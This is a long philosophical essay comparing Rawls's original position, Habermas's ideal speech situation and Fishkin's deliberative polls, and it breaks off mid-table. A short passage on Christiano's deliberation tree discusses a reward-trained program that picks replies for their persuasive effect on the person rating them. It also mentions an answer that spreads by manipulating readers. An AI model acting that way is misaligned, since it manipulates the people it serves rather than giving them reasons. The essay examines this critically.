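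Rawls admits that maximin is usually a bad rule. If one gamble pays either 0 or 1,000 and another pays either 0.001 or 1, maximin favours the second, which few people would take without a special reason. Rawls gives three features of a situation that make the rule more plausible: the chooser has little or no idea how likely the outcomes are, she cares little about gaining more than the minimum she can guarantee, and the other options could turn out in ways she could hardly accept.

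These features support B over A fairly well if nobody can live decently on 2. They support B over C much less well. If 6 is enough for a decent life, no outcome of C is intolerable, and a party might reasonably care about the chance of getting 21 instead of 12.

A related objection is that the difference principle could forbid a change that brought the better-off a billion dollars if it cost the worst-off a penny. Rawls replies that such cases do not arise in practice. He designed the principle for whole systems of institutions, in which open education and competition for jobs tend to reduce large differences in income. This makes the extreme case unlikely, but the reply does not apply to an ordinary gap like the one between B and C.

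Some of Rawls's arguments rest on publicity and the strains of commitment rather than on caution about unknown odds. In A, people in the worst-off group would have to live on 2 all their lives, knowing that the justification was that others had more. Rawls doubts that anyone could promise in good faith to accept this. He thinks people come to support institutions that visibly serve their own good, and that they find it easier to respect themselves in a society that does not require them to accept poorer lives so that others can gain. He argues that utilitarianism requires much stronger sympathy between citizens. These are good reasons to reject A, but they are again weaker against C, because the floor already gives the worst-off public protection.

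In the preface he wrote in 1990, Rawls said he would now have the parties make two separate comparisons. They would first choose between his principles as a whole and average utility, and then between his principles and a version that keeps equal liberties and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility. He still supported the difference principle, but conceded that the case for it was "less evident" and would probably never be as strong as the case for liberty and opportunity.

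### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar restriction on knowledge in the 1950s and reached a utilitarian conclusion. In his model, the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Rawls reconstructs this kind of reasoning in stages by imagining someone who must decide which of several societies to join.

A person choosing which society to join can predict how well she would do in each, without using probabilities, if she knows her talents and has detailed information about the societies. If she is unsure what position she would get, she can multiply the utility of each position by her chance of holding it and add up the results. If she knows nothing about herself and treats herself as equally likely to be any of a society's n members, whose utilities are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, her expected utility is u₁/n + u₂/n + … + uₙ/n. This is the society's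 average utility, so her expected utility is highest in the society with the highest average.

If utility is the same as income, she picks A. But economists now commonly measure utility by the gambles a person would accept, which takes dislike of risk into account, and Harsanyi showed how to state the average principle with such a measure. For example, if utility is the square root of income, a rise from 1 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 4 to 9. She then picks C, as the last column of the table shows, because the 30 in A no longer makes up for the 2.

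A stronger dislike of risk eventually leads her to B. If utility is −1/income, C is still slightly ahead, but if it is −1/income², B comes first. Rawls accepts the general point. He suggests that people facing such an important choice might reasonably be so averse to risk that the average principle would give almost the same results as the difference principle, which he would then prefer for its simplicity.

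His main reply is that the parties have no basis for assuming they are equally likely to be anyone. That assumption comes from the principle of insufficient reason, by which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence about them. For example, if you draw a ball from one of two urns and do not know which, you assign each urn a probability of one half. Rawls's parties reject such estimates when the stakes are this high, partly because they have to justify their choice to their descendants. They would also have less information than the table gives, since they do not know how large the groups are or what the possible economies look like. B has a higher expected income than A only if a party is more than three times as likely to land in the worst-off group as in the best-off one. On Rawls's account, the parties cannot tell whether this is so.

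The economist F. Y. Edgeworth argued that a policy of maximizing utility would benefit every individual over a long series of decisions, because good and bad luck would even out. Rawls replies that this would require many small, independent decisions whose effects fell on people more or less at random. When a country removes its tariffs on imported food, industrial workers may gain and landowners may lose permanently, and later decisions may never compensate the landowners.

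This is a good answer to Edgeworth, but it does not defeat Harsanyi, who needs only a rule for choosing in ignorance. Rawls says he has "simply assumed" that it is rational to use probabilities in a decision only if they rest on particular facts. He complains that appealing to equal chances is an indirect way of stipulating the principle of utility. A utilitarian could reply that refusing to use equal chances, and then attending mostly to the worst case, stipulates the difference principle just as indirectly.

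Rawls's other reply is that the utilities the chooser adds up may not form a meaningful total, because they are not based on a single set of aims. In an ordinary gamble, a person judges every outcome by her own preferences. In Harsanyi's model, she might become a monk or an art collector, and she counts each life at its value to the person living it. Rawls allows that the parties could agree on rules for comparing different people's satisfaction, and that the average principle would then follow. But they would have to be "bare-persons", ready to accept whatever aims they were given, whereas his own parties know that they have some fundamental aims to protect, without knowing which. This objection makes little difference to the choice between A, B and C, because all the incomes in that example are on the same scale. It matters more for religious freedom, where people disagree about what makes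 a life go well.

Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen the average principle in the original position even at the risk of becoming a slave. The slaves might object that nobody ever made such a choice, but Rawls says this would be a mistake, because his own theory also relies on a hypothetical choice. To refute the slaveholder, one must show that the parties would reject his principle. The veil of ignorance is not enough to show this, because which principle the parties choose behind it also depends on how they make decisions when they do not know the odds.

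### The charge that Rawls arranged the result

Rawls accepts that the conditions of the choice determine which principles people choose. He conjectures that for each traditional conception of justice, including utilitarianism, we could describe an initial situation in which people would choose it. A critic can therefore ask why we should prefer his description to one that leads to a different conception.

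Rawls revised the original position because his first description of it did not protect future generations. The parties know that they are all alive at the same time and that they cannot change whether earlier generations saved, so they could agree to save nothing for posterity. To avoid this, Rawls suggested treating them as heads of families who care about their descendants. The feminist philosopher Susan Okin objected that this left wives without representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's defence is that the parties do not know their own sex, and his revised edition offers another solution, in which they choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Either change gives later generations some protection.

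Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, makes the charge more generally, arguing that Rawls presents his method as objective but that in one work after another it supports his own liberal outlook. Alican concentrates on a 1951 paper in which Rawls justified principles by how well they explained the considered judgments of competent judges. A judgment counted as considered only if nearly all such judges agreed on it. Alican argues that a method this strict can justify only what most people already accept, so Rawls must rely on something else to reach distinctively liberal principles.

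Alican holds that the problem continues in Rawls's later work, but it applies only partly to the original position. The parties do not pool their moral opinions, and conditions that each seem modest could together have a surprising result. Rawls answers the charge with reflective equilibrium, in which he works "from both ends" and may revise either the conditions or his moral judgments. Since he openly adjusts the conditions, the objection has to be that some of them are unreasonable in themselves.

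Some conditions of the original position are easy to defend. A rich man might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust and a poor man might propose the opposite, but most people would agree that neither should get his way because of what he happens to own. The principle of equal liberties has support from both the original position and firm convictions, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is wrong.

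The charge of rigging is strongest against the difference principle, which has less support. To show that the parties behind the veil would choose B over C, Rawls needs his contested assumptions about probability and risk. He also admits that we are much less confident about the correct distribution of wealth than about intolerance. If the conditions are disputed and we have no firm judgment to check the result against, adjusting the conditions and our judgments to fit each other cannot settle much.

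Other critics accept the method but dispute how Rawls set it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions those who think he should have included beneficence or let the parties know their final aims, and utilitarians who deny that fundamental principles have to be public. Robert Nozick held that people have property rights before any society exists, which would make the original position the wrong starting point.

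If the conditions already contain the reasons for the principles, one may also ask what the agreement adds. David Hume raised a similar objection to Locke. T. M. Scanlon argued that self-interested choice behind a veil distracts from the real justification, which is that people with a sense of justice could accept the principles in their own society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the agreement connects the reasons to the principles, much as rules of inference connect axioms to a theorem. This comparison somewhat overstates the connection, because rules of inference determine whether a proof is valid, while Rawls later accepted that the parties' reasoning could not be fully deductive and that weighing their reasons would take judgment.

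### Citizens who disagree about the good

In 1971 Rawls offered a Kantian interpretation of his theory, on which people act autonomously when they follow principles they would choose as free and equal rational beings. He developed this interpretation in "Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory" (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original position now modeled an ideal of the person. Such a person has two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. Because the procedure was supposed to represent everything relevant in practical reason, its result would be objectively correct.

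Rawls also changed his account of primary goods. In the 1990 preface, he says he had left it unclear whether they were simply things people tend to want. He now defines them as what people need as free and equal citizens, whatever they happen to desire. The parties' list of goods therefore depends on a moral ideal, and a utilitarian who rejects that ideal has another reason to reject the list.

This Kantian foundation was a problem for a society whose members disagree about morality and religion. A devout citizen may believe that moral law comes from God and reject the idea that people give it to themselves. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls no longer asked such a citizen to accept Kant's view of human nature. He took the idea of free and equal citizens from the public culture of democracies and used the original position as a device of representation, a way for citizens to work out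 what that idea implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he neither affirmed nor denied that moral judgments can be true. He claimed objectivity for his principles only among reasonable people who already see themselves as free and equal citizens and want fair terms of cooperation.

The constitutive reading, which holds that principles are just because the parties would choose them, therefore has a narrower scope than before. Someone who does not regard others as equal citizens could understand the whole argument and still have no reason to accept its conclusion.

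Rawls also came to expect less agreement among those who do accept the starting point. *The Second Coming of Political Liberalism*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how he first held that no comprehensive view of justice could be the basis of a free society's politics, and later accepted that his own conception is one of a family of reasonable liberal ones. Under his principle of legitimacy, political power is justified when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. So it seems a government could protect equal liberties, choose C and be legitimate, even if Rawls would still argue for B.

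### What a designer would have to specify

A designer who wants Christiano's deliberation tree to give the answers the parties would give has to decide what the person at each node knows. She remembers her own job and income, so the designer must either remove those memories or tell her to argue as if she lacked them. Rawls warns that our own inclinations will probably influence us when we try to argue under such restrictions. The people at the other nodes could check her arguments for bias, but they share her inclinations.

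She also needs an aim, because otherwise she would use her own values, which may include sympathy for pensioners or a strong religious faith. To follow Rawls's procedure, she would have to seek only primary goods, and the designer would have to list them and specify how much income makes up for how much authority or opportunity. The designer should also state in the question that the principles will be public and permanent, since a person asked only for the best division of income might not consider whether the people who do worst under it could accept it.

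Rawls had the parties choose from a short list of principles, whereas Christiano hoped that nodes would find proposals nobody had thought of. Letting nodes add options removes the limit that made Rawls's comparison manageable, and a principle that beats every other on the current list may lose to one a node thinks of later.

A designer can easily overlook the rule for choosing without known odds. Copies of the same woman, behind the same veil and given the same three economies, could choose A, B or C depending on whether each copy maximizes expected income, uses maximin or takes square roots. If the designer doesn't specify a rule, the woman's own attitude to risk will probably decide her answer, although the veil is meant to hide that attitude from her.

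Finally, the designer has to say who may revise these instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls distinguished the standpoint of the parties from that of "you and me", who judge the whole theory by whether it fits our considered convictions. The parties cannot change the conditions under which they choose. In the tree, a node could ask whether its instructions were fair, and the condition J = R[J] would not stop it from acting on the reply. Keeping Rawls's division of labour would require the nodes to treat their instructions as fixed, and an actual person outside the tree to compare the answers with her own convictions and decide whether to change the question.

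## Habermas's ideal speech situation

Participants in Habermas's ideal speech situation know who they are, whereas Rawls takes that knowledge away so that no one can exploit it. A pensioner and a taxpayer can each argue from their own position, so fairness has to come from the rules of the argument.

Habermas died on 14 March 2026, aged 96. According to Pensky (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas*, he was a public commentator for over seventy years, guided by the belief that Germans had a duty to build a democratic culture after Nazism. In a history of public discussion published in 1962, Habermas identified an ideal of open and critical discussion among equals in eighteenth-century salons. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, real salons probably never lived up to this ideal, but Habermas denied that the ideal was mere ideology. He later tried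 to show that anyone who argues honestly relies on it.

### What a speaker has to be ready to defend

Suppose a minister tells a pensioner, "The new pension will cover your rent, and you ought to accept it." On Habermas's account, the minister makes three validity claims: that the statement about the rent is true, that the demand is right, and that he means what he says. The pensioner may challenge any of them, and by speaking the minister has implicitly guaranteed that he could give reasons. She can judge his sincerity only by watching how he behaves, but the other two claims call for argument. Melchior (1992) writes in *Postmoderne Konflikte um den Konsensus-Begriff* that we claim truth for a statement by asserting it, and that only argument can justify that claim.

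Habermas calls it discourse when people stop to argue about a disputed claim, each aiming to convince the other. If a minister instead threatens to stop a pensioner's payments, the pensioner may give in without changing her mind. Habermas calls such a threat strategic action, and he held that strategic uses of language depend on honest ones, much as a liar depends on other people expecting the truth. Most commentators think he failed to prove this, according to the newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*.

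Habermas's account of argument probably doesn't need the broader claim. It needs only the narrower one, that people who try to convince others with reasons must treat certain conditions as satisfied. But that claim doesn't apply to a minister who would rather threaten than argue.

### The conditions of honest argument

In "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth", 1973), Habermas described the ideal speech situation in terms of four equal chances. First, everyone who might take part has an equal chance to open a discussion and continue it through questions and replies. Second, they have an equal chance to offer interpretations, assertions and justifications and to challenge those of others, so that no assumption is permanently exempt from criticism.

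The remaining two conditions concern the participants' relationships outside the discussion. Participants must have equal chances to express their attitudes, feelings and wishes, and equal chances to give and refuse orders, make promises and call one another to account. An employee who would lose his job for contradicting his employer does not have these chances, even if a chairman gives each of them ten minutes to speak.

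Ten years later Habermas used a simpler list, which he took from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

1. Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No one may use coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, to prevent a speaker from exercising these rights.

Habermas presented these rules as examples rather than a complete list. He identified such rules by looking for performative contradictions, in which the content of a statement conflicts with what the speaker does by making it. A standard example is "It is raining, but I don't believe it." A committee would contradict itself in a similar way if it announced that, by keeping the pensioners out of the room, it had convinced everyone concerned that the pension cut was fair, because excluding the pensioners may silence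 them but does not convince them.

Habermas's colleague Karl-Otto Apel thought that the norms of a minimal ethics followed directly from what speakers must presuppose. Habermas thought that the test could identify the rules of argument but not justify them, and that no particular moral norm followed from the rules alone. For example, if I argue with a pensioner about her rent, the rules require me to let her answer, but they don't by themselves require me to help her pay it.

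### From rules of argument to a moral principle

Under the discourse principle (D), a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse, meaning a discussion about what people should do. Habermas (1998) specifies in *Communicative Ethics* that they must accept it because the reasons convince them, so a contract that each party signs for its own advantage would not count.

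The discourse principle (D) leaves open how participants should test a norm. For moral norms, Habermas proposes the principle of universalization (U). Under (U), a norm is valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values. An earlier wording made this only a necessary condition and added that people must prefer these effects to those of the known alternatives.

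Habermas tries to derive (U) from four things that people presuppose when they argue: that they have excluded nobody who could make a relevant contribution, that everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, that everyone means what they say, and that nobody is coerced. From the first two he infers that only reasons giving equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the result, since anyone whose interests a proposal neglects is there to object. Without deception or coercion, only reasons can affect the result. And since the participants all want to reach agreement, they have to accept the norm together. Combining these points with the idea in (D) of what it means to justify a norm gives (U).

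The inference to equal weight is the weakest step. An aristocrat could let everyone speak, answer every question sincerely, and still argue that the interests of noble families matter more. The rules require him to hear the commoners' objections but not to count their interests equally. If the commoners had grown up with the same beliefs, they might even agree with him.

Habermas could reply that such beliefs result from hidden coercion, but then the ban on coercion already contains a view about which reasons ought to convince people. This would support critics who call the derivation circular. He answers these critics that the presuppositions are not moral. Unrestricted access to a discussion does not imply that moral norms bind everyone, and the duty of truthfulness applies only within the argument. That answer avoids the circle, but the less moral content the presuppositions have, the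 harder it is to derive a moral principle from them.

Almost nobody thinks the derivation works, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names only one possible exception among Habermas's followers, William Rehg. Habermas gradually came to present (U) as a hypothesis and supported it with a theory of how modern societies develop. The philosopher Amy Allen objects that this theory treats European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life. Seyla Benhabib would drop (U) and openly assume universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity as moral premises. Her proposal cannot persuade someone who rejects those premises, but it is clearer about where the equality comes from.

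### A need that nobody had foreseen

For example, suppose a group uses (U) to test the norm that adult children ought to support parents who cannot support themselves. Most of the group find its effects acceptable because elderly parents would be more secure, taxes would fall, and children with very low incomes would not have to pay. Then a woman explains that her father beat her when she was a child, and that she has spent twenty years making sure he cannot find her. If everyone followed the norm, she would have to deal with him again.

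The others had thought of the norm as a matter of money, so nobody had considered this. Someone suggests that she just wants to avoid paying. She replies that she would pay willingly but needs to stay hidden. Habermas expects this kind of correction, because he requires participants to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, including the language they use. Her need counts even though few people are in her position, because a norm is valid only if each person concerned could accept it.

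Suppose the participants change the norm so that adult children pay into a public fund that supports the parents, and neither side learns where the other lives. They also propose that parents who harmed their children should receive nothing. The father, who is also affected by the norm, objects that nobody should lose the means to live because of an accusation. The others drop that part and keep the fund. This is the kind of agreement Habermas has in mind if the woman now accepts the norm because she is convinced that even her father's need counts, but not if she accepts it because she is exhausted or because the others have offered her money to stop objecting.

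The discussion might also have ended without a version that everyone could accept, and then (U) would not have supplied a valid norm. (U) covers only foreseeable effects, and what people can foresee depends partly on who is speaking. Following the legal theorist Klaus Günther, Habermas later added a separate discussion about application for cases that nobody anticipated. In it, the people immediately involved ask whether a norm they already accept as valid is appropriate to their situation.

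### Whether agreement can show that something is true

In the early 1970s Habermas gave a similar account of truth. On this account, someone who asserts that a drug is safe implies that everyone would agree if they could discuss it for long enough under ideal conditions. He even called the potential agreement of all others the condition for a statement's truth.

The philosopher Albrecht Wellmer objected in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986) that this account is either false or empty. Suppose a group of doctors agree that a drug is safe. They all had equal chances to speak, and nobody lied or made threats, but they overlooked a dangerous side effect. If the ideal conditions concern only how people speak to one another, then people can satisfy them and still be wrong. We could add the condition that the doctors recognize good evidence. Their agreement would then be reliable, but we would need to know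 which evidence was good to know that they had met this condition. We would then learn nothing new about the drug from their agreement.

In two texts from 1971, Habermas required competence, but he later relied on the form of the discussion alone. Christiano faces the same problem in the case of the four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would be poor however well the procedure worked.

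Melchior argues that Habermas was explaining what it means to call something true, not defining truth or offering a criterion for recognizing it. On this reading, a doctor who says that a drug is safe takes on an obligation to defend the statement against objections. That could be right even if nobody can use an ideal agreement to find out which drugs are safe. This reading is a good reply to the charge of emptiness, but it rules out using the ideal as a test and does not fit Habermas's strongest early statements very well.

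Habermas soon saw the difficulties with the theory, and he never allowed "Wahrheitstheorien" to appear in English. A statement may still be false however well people justify it. If no record survives of how many loaves a baker sold on a particular day in 1400, people could discuss the question forever without finding the number, or they could agree on a wrong one. On Habermas's later view, the world makes a statement true and agreement is only a sign of its truth.

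Habermas treated moral norms differently, writing that rational acceptance "makes a constructive contribution to the validity of moral norms". In the terms used for Rawls's examples of cakes, trials and bets, he adopted the evidential reading for truth and kept much of the constitutive reading for rightness, although he also thought that moral insight involves some discovery.

Wellmer's objection therefore still matters for norms. Suppose that the woman in the discussion about parents had come to believe that she deserved the beatings, and accepted the original norm for that reason. She had an equal chance to speak, and nobody in the room put pressure on her. Habermas's later conditions exclude self-deception as well as deception, so he can deny that her acceptance counts. But to tell that she was deceiving herself, someone would have to judge her reasons, because checking that the participants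 had followed the rules would not reveal it.

### Conditions that no discussion can meet

A perfect discussion would need unlimited time, because someone might always raise another objection. It would also have to include everyone affected, some of whom may not have been born yet. Even if a discussion met these conditions, nobody could confirm it, because some pressure or exclusion might have gone unnoticed.

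Habermas responded by reinterpreting the conditions. At first he wrote as if they described an ideal state that real discussions should approximate. According to the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later thought that this treated the ideal too much like something that might exist, and he came to describe the conditions as unavoidable presuppositions instead. People who argue seriously have to assume that nobody is hiding or suppressing relevant reasons, although they know that this is rarely quite true. They may treat the result as reasonable until they find obvious exclusion or manipulation, which would give them grounds to reopen the question.

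This also means that nobody has to finish an infinite discussion. Someone who claims a statement is true only has to accept an obligation to defend it against future objections. Habermas (2021), in *Once again*, gives a similar role to the requirement that a discussion include everyone affected. Participants know they have not met this requirement, which reminds them that they may be wrong.

The revised theory no longer requires the impossible, but it makes every result provisional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, for many moral rules, the best we can hope for is an argument that has not convinced everyone but that nobody has conclusively defeated. This may be enough when people can correct a mistake later. It is less helpful to a parliament that must decide by Friday whether to close a pension fund, because a pensioner who loses their home as a result will not get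 it back if an objection succeeds next year.

### Whose way of speaking counts

The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that norms of good argument can exclude people who have every formal right to speak. Listeners tend to take an orderly, unemotional argument more seriously than other ways of speaking, and privileged people have had more practice making one. The woman who is hiding from her father might speak angrily and tell her story out of order. An economist who follows her with three numbered points may seem to have the better argument even if he has not answered her.

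Alexy's rules do not require any particular style of speaking, and they explicitly allow people to express attitudes and needs. Many theorists of deliberation now accept stories and rhetoric alongside formal argument. Habermas also requires listeners to revise their own descriptions, which helps the speaker because they then share responsibility for understanding her.

These replies weaken the criticism but do not fully answer it. Habermas allows participants to argue about what counts as a good argument, so the woman could say that the others are wrong to discount her story. But she would have to win that dispute too, and the economist would again have the advantage. In real groups, people with equal rights to speak often do not get an equal hearing.

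### Democracy without a model discussion

Organizers of citizens' assemblies often treat the ideal speech situation as a standard to meet. They provide information, select members at random to make participation more equal, and employ moderators to keep the exchange fair. Researchers have also scored parliamentary debates against the ideal. According to a recent argument in democratic theory, using the ideal this way misunderstands Habermas, because his theory of democracy does not rest on any practice modeled on ideal speech.

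Good evidence supports this reading. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas criticized the philosopher Joshua Cohen for proposing that institutions should mirror an ideal procedure as far as possible, arguing that democratic procedures depend on surroundings they cannot regulate. In his own theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as having two tracks, people first discover problems through informal public discussion, such as conversation and the work of social movements. They then press these problems on parliament, which debates them and makes laws. In one of his last books, Habermas called the practical interpretation of the ideal speech situation a persistent misunderstanding of his work.

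On this account, democracy depends on citizens who expect the government to answer objections and who protest when it does not. The conditions of ideal speech are useful because actual politics falls short of them. Pensioners whom a parliament has ignored, for example, can appeal to a standard that its members already claim to follow. Organized forums can do harm, on this view, because their sponsors choose the agenda and can present the event as proof that the public has been consulted.

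This is a convincing interpretation of Habermas, and it answers critics such as the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who accused him of trying to end political conflict through rational consensus. But it does not show that democracies would be better off without organized forums. An assembly where someone raises a neglected need may start the wider debate Habermas wanted, and outsiders can check how an assembly worked much more easily than they can assess a whole political culture.

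### The conditions in a deliberation tree

Suppose someone uses Christiano's deliberation tree to answer the question about supporting parents. The template person is a woman who had a happy childhood. At the top node, she asks a copy of herself how much a typical family could afford to pay.

The tree meets several of the conditions trivially because its nodes are all copies of one woman. No copy can dismiss another from a job or offer it money. The copies have the same aims, so they have little reason to lie to one another, and they have the same skills and the same few days to work. Each can express the woman's attitudes and needs, since they are also its own. These conditions are difficult to meet in a real group because people differ in power and interests. However, the tree does nothing to correct the woman's self-deception, which every copy shares.

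The right to question any assertion applies mainly downward. A node can doubt a reply from below and ask another copy to check it. But suppose the node working on family incomes suspects that money is the wrong thing to ask about. It can say so in its reply, but it cannot ask the node above to explain the question, or respond if that node dismisses the point. Strong HCH allows follow-up messages, which would remove this restriction between nodes that are in contact.

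Recursive human deliberation also fails the 1973 condition of equal chances to give and refuse orders, because the node that asks a question also decides what to do with the reply. As a result, a good objection from far down the tree may never reach the top. The inequality is not unfair to anybody, since the same person gives and receives the orders.

The ban on coercion is harder to assess. Christiano's answer V, which leads everyone who reads it to repeat it, contains no threats, but it changes people's minds without giving them a good reason. Habermas wanted only "the unforced force of the better argument" to change people's minds. In a public discussion, somebody whom V did not affect might notice what was happening, but the tree is unlikely to include such a person because every reader is the same woman.

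The tree fails the first of Alexy's rules whenever a question concerns other people, because only the template person can take part. The person at one node might ask who could object to the norm, and the person at another might think of a daughter in hiding. But if they imagine that she mainly wants to avoid paying, she can't correct them. This doesn't matter for a chess problem, which doesn't involve anyone's needs.

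(U)'s requirement of joint acceptance does not apply to the tree. The nodes do not have to agree with one another, and none of them will live under the norm. The tree's answer is whatever the top node writes.

The tree comes closer to unlimited time than any real discussion does, because nodes can keep passing questions to further nodes. But it copies the woman as she is at one moment, and nobody can join later with an experience she has not had. This helps make its answer definite enough to serve as a definition, whereas Habermas wanted results to stay open to people who had not yet spoken.

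Sincerity becomes a more serious problem if a program supplies the replies. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots are not communicative agents in Habermas's sense. On this view, claims to truth, rightness and sincerity depend on a speaker's relation to the world, to other people and to an inner life, and chatbots lack all three. Monti thinks systems that could show which training sources most influenced a statement would reduce the problem but not remove it.

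A program that accurately predicts what the woman would write may not need to be sincere, because she can judge the predicted argument on its merits. The reward-based version of the tree is more troubling because the program searches for the reply she will rate most highly, and so selects replies for their effect on her. Habermas would class that as strategic action if a person did it, even if every sentence in the reply were true.

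## Fishkin's deliberative polls and what they have found

Fishkin treats deliberation as a matter of degree, with Habermas's ideal speech situation as an upper limit that no real discussion can reach. In a deliberative poll, he tries to bring a sample of citizens closer to that ideal than ordinary political conversation does, and then records what they think.

Fishkin was responding to a weakness of ordinary polls. A good poll's random sample gives every citizen an equal chance to be heard, but many respondents have barely thought about a question before the interviewer asks it. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that reforms such as referendums and primary elections have likewise given citizens more equal power but reduced the thought behind decisions. A deliberative poll combines equality and thought on a small scale. According to Stanford News,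 Fishkin began exploring the idea in 1988, and organizers have since used it more than 110 times in 30 countries.

### From the first survey to the last

Suppose a government wants to know what citizens would think, after careful consideration, about raising pensions by taxing high incomes. The organizers of a deliberative poll draw a random sample of citizens and ask them how strongly they support various proposals. They then invite these people to an event, often offering to pay them so that those with little interest in politics will come too.

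People who accept the invitation receive a briefing that sets out the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board, whose members have different stakes in the issue, typically checks the briefing for balance and accuracy. In the weeks before the event, participants often start reading about the subject and discussing it, though mostly with people like themselves.

The participants then meet, usually for a weekend. The organizers randomly assign them to small groups, so a pensioner who normally discusses politics with other pensioners may sit next to a student. A trained moderator encourages quiet members, restrains talkative ones, and makes sure the group hears every major argument in the briefing. Each group also prepares questions for experts and politicians with opposing views, who answer them in front of the whole sample. The questions are usually ones the experts disagree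 on, such as whether a higher tax would drive people abroad.

At the end, the participants answer the original questions again in confidence. Many polls also have a control group of people who answer the same questions but do not deliberate. If a scandal in the news had changed everyone's mind about pensions, the control group's answers would show it.

The groups do not vote on the proposals or try to reach a consensus. They have to agree only on which questions to put to the experts, and they often choose a question because they disagree about the answer. On a jury, the need for a verdict puts pressure on the minority to give in. Fishkin wants to know what each person has come to think, so he collects final opinions by questionnaire, which will show any convergence, and never asks participants to reveal them to the group. A deliberative poll can succeed even if 55% support the pension rise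 and 45% oppose it, whereas Habermas counts a norm as valid only if everyone concerned could accept it.

### Real participants in place of stipulated ones

Fishkin and Luskin compare deliberative polling to Rawls's original position. Both indicate what people would decide under better conditions, which gives others some reason to take the result seriously. But Rawls had to stipulate how his parties reason, and small changes to those stipulations, such as replacing maximin with equal chances, can lead to very different principles. Fishkin and Luskin propose to replace these "controversial stipulations" with the behaviour of real participants. Participants bring their own attitudes to risk, so nobody has to specify how much they should accept.

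This removes one source of arbitrariness, but the organizers still make many choices. Fishkin and Luskin want discussion to be informed, balanced and civil. They also want participants to judge arguments on their merits and the discussion to cover every view that a significant portion of the population holds. The last condition would not guarantee a hearing for the daughter hiding from her father, since few people are in her position. Unlike people behind the veil of ignorance, participants also know their own incomes, so a rich man can oppose the tax simply because he would have to pay it.

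Sponsors usually choose the subject too. O'Flynn and Sood complain in *What Would Dahl Say?* that outsiders can rarely find out how organizers put the briefing together. They point out that a group hostile to immigration could pair immigrants' rights with terrorism, while a friendlier group could pair them with global capital. Participants in the two polls might behave impeccably and still reach different conclusions because they were asked to discuss different things.

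### The attitude a person would hold on full consideration

We need a standard to judge whether deliberation has improved people's opinions or only changed them. Researchers who study deliberative polls use the full-consideration attitude (A*), the view a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. By definition, it best fits the person's own values and interests, so it may differ between a pensioner and a taxpayer.

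Let A be the person's actual attitude, on a scale from 0 (strongest opposition) to 1 (strongest support). The attitude's appropriateness is 1 − |A − A*|, which is 1 when A and A* match and falls as they move apart. Suppose a man's A* on the pension rise is 0.5. If his attitude moves from 0.8 to 0.6, its appropriateness rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If his A* were instead 0.9, the same move would lower its appropriateness from 0.9 to 0.7.

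The organizers see only the 0.8 and the 0.6. Nobody observes A*, so no poll can show directly that a participant came closer to it. This reading treats the poll as evidence about A*, but we cannot check the poll against cases where we already know the answer. With Christiano's definition, someone with a working oracle could at least test a particular answer, but nobody can give a participant unlimited information and observe the result.

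The indirect evidence is fairly encouraging. Fishkin and Luskin report that participants usually learn a lot, and that those who know most at the end account for a disproportionate share of the change in opinion. Participants' policy views also fit their values and factual beliefs better afterwards. In a 1999 poll on whether Australia should become a republic, the share who knew how the prime minister could dismiss the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%, and support for the proposal rose by 16%. A Danish poll on joining the euro in 2000 produced no appreciable change. Fishkin and Luskin suggest that Danes were already well informed after six earlier referendums on Europe.

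We would expect all of this if people were moving towards their full-consideration attitudes. However, a skilfully slanted briefing would also teach people facts, and it would most affect those who studied it most closely.

### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll took place in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, shortly before the American presidential primaries. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* The organizers brought together 526 registered voters from across the country, of whom 523 completed the event, and surveyed a control group of 844. Participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

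The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the rating scale, at least 15% of Republicans chose the other end, and a majority of each party was on the same side of the scale as its extreme members. After the weekend, the parties were closer together on 22 of the 26, and the researchers counted 19 of these changes as statistically significant. The table shows average ratings for five of the 26 proposals.

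| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 | 2.92 | 2.41 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 | 5.05 | 3.77 |
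| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 | 4.14 | 2.16 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 | 6.49 | 4.61 | 4.58 | 1.74 | 1.91 |

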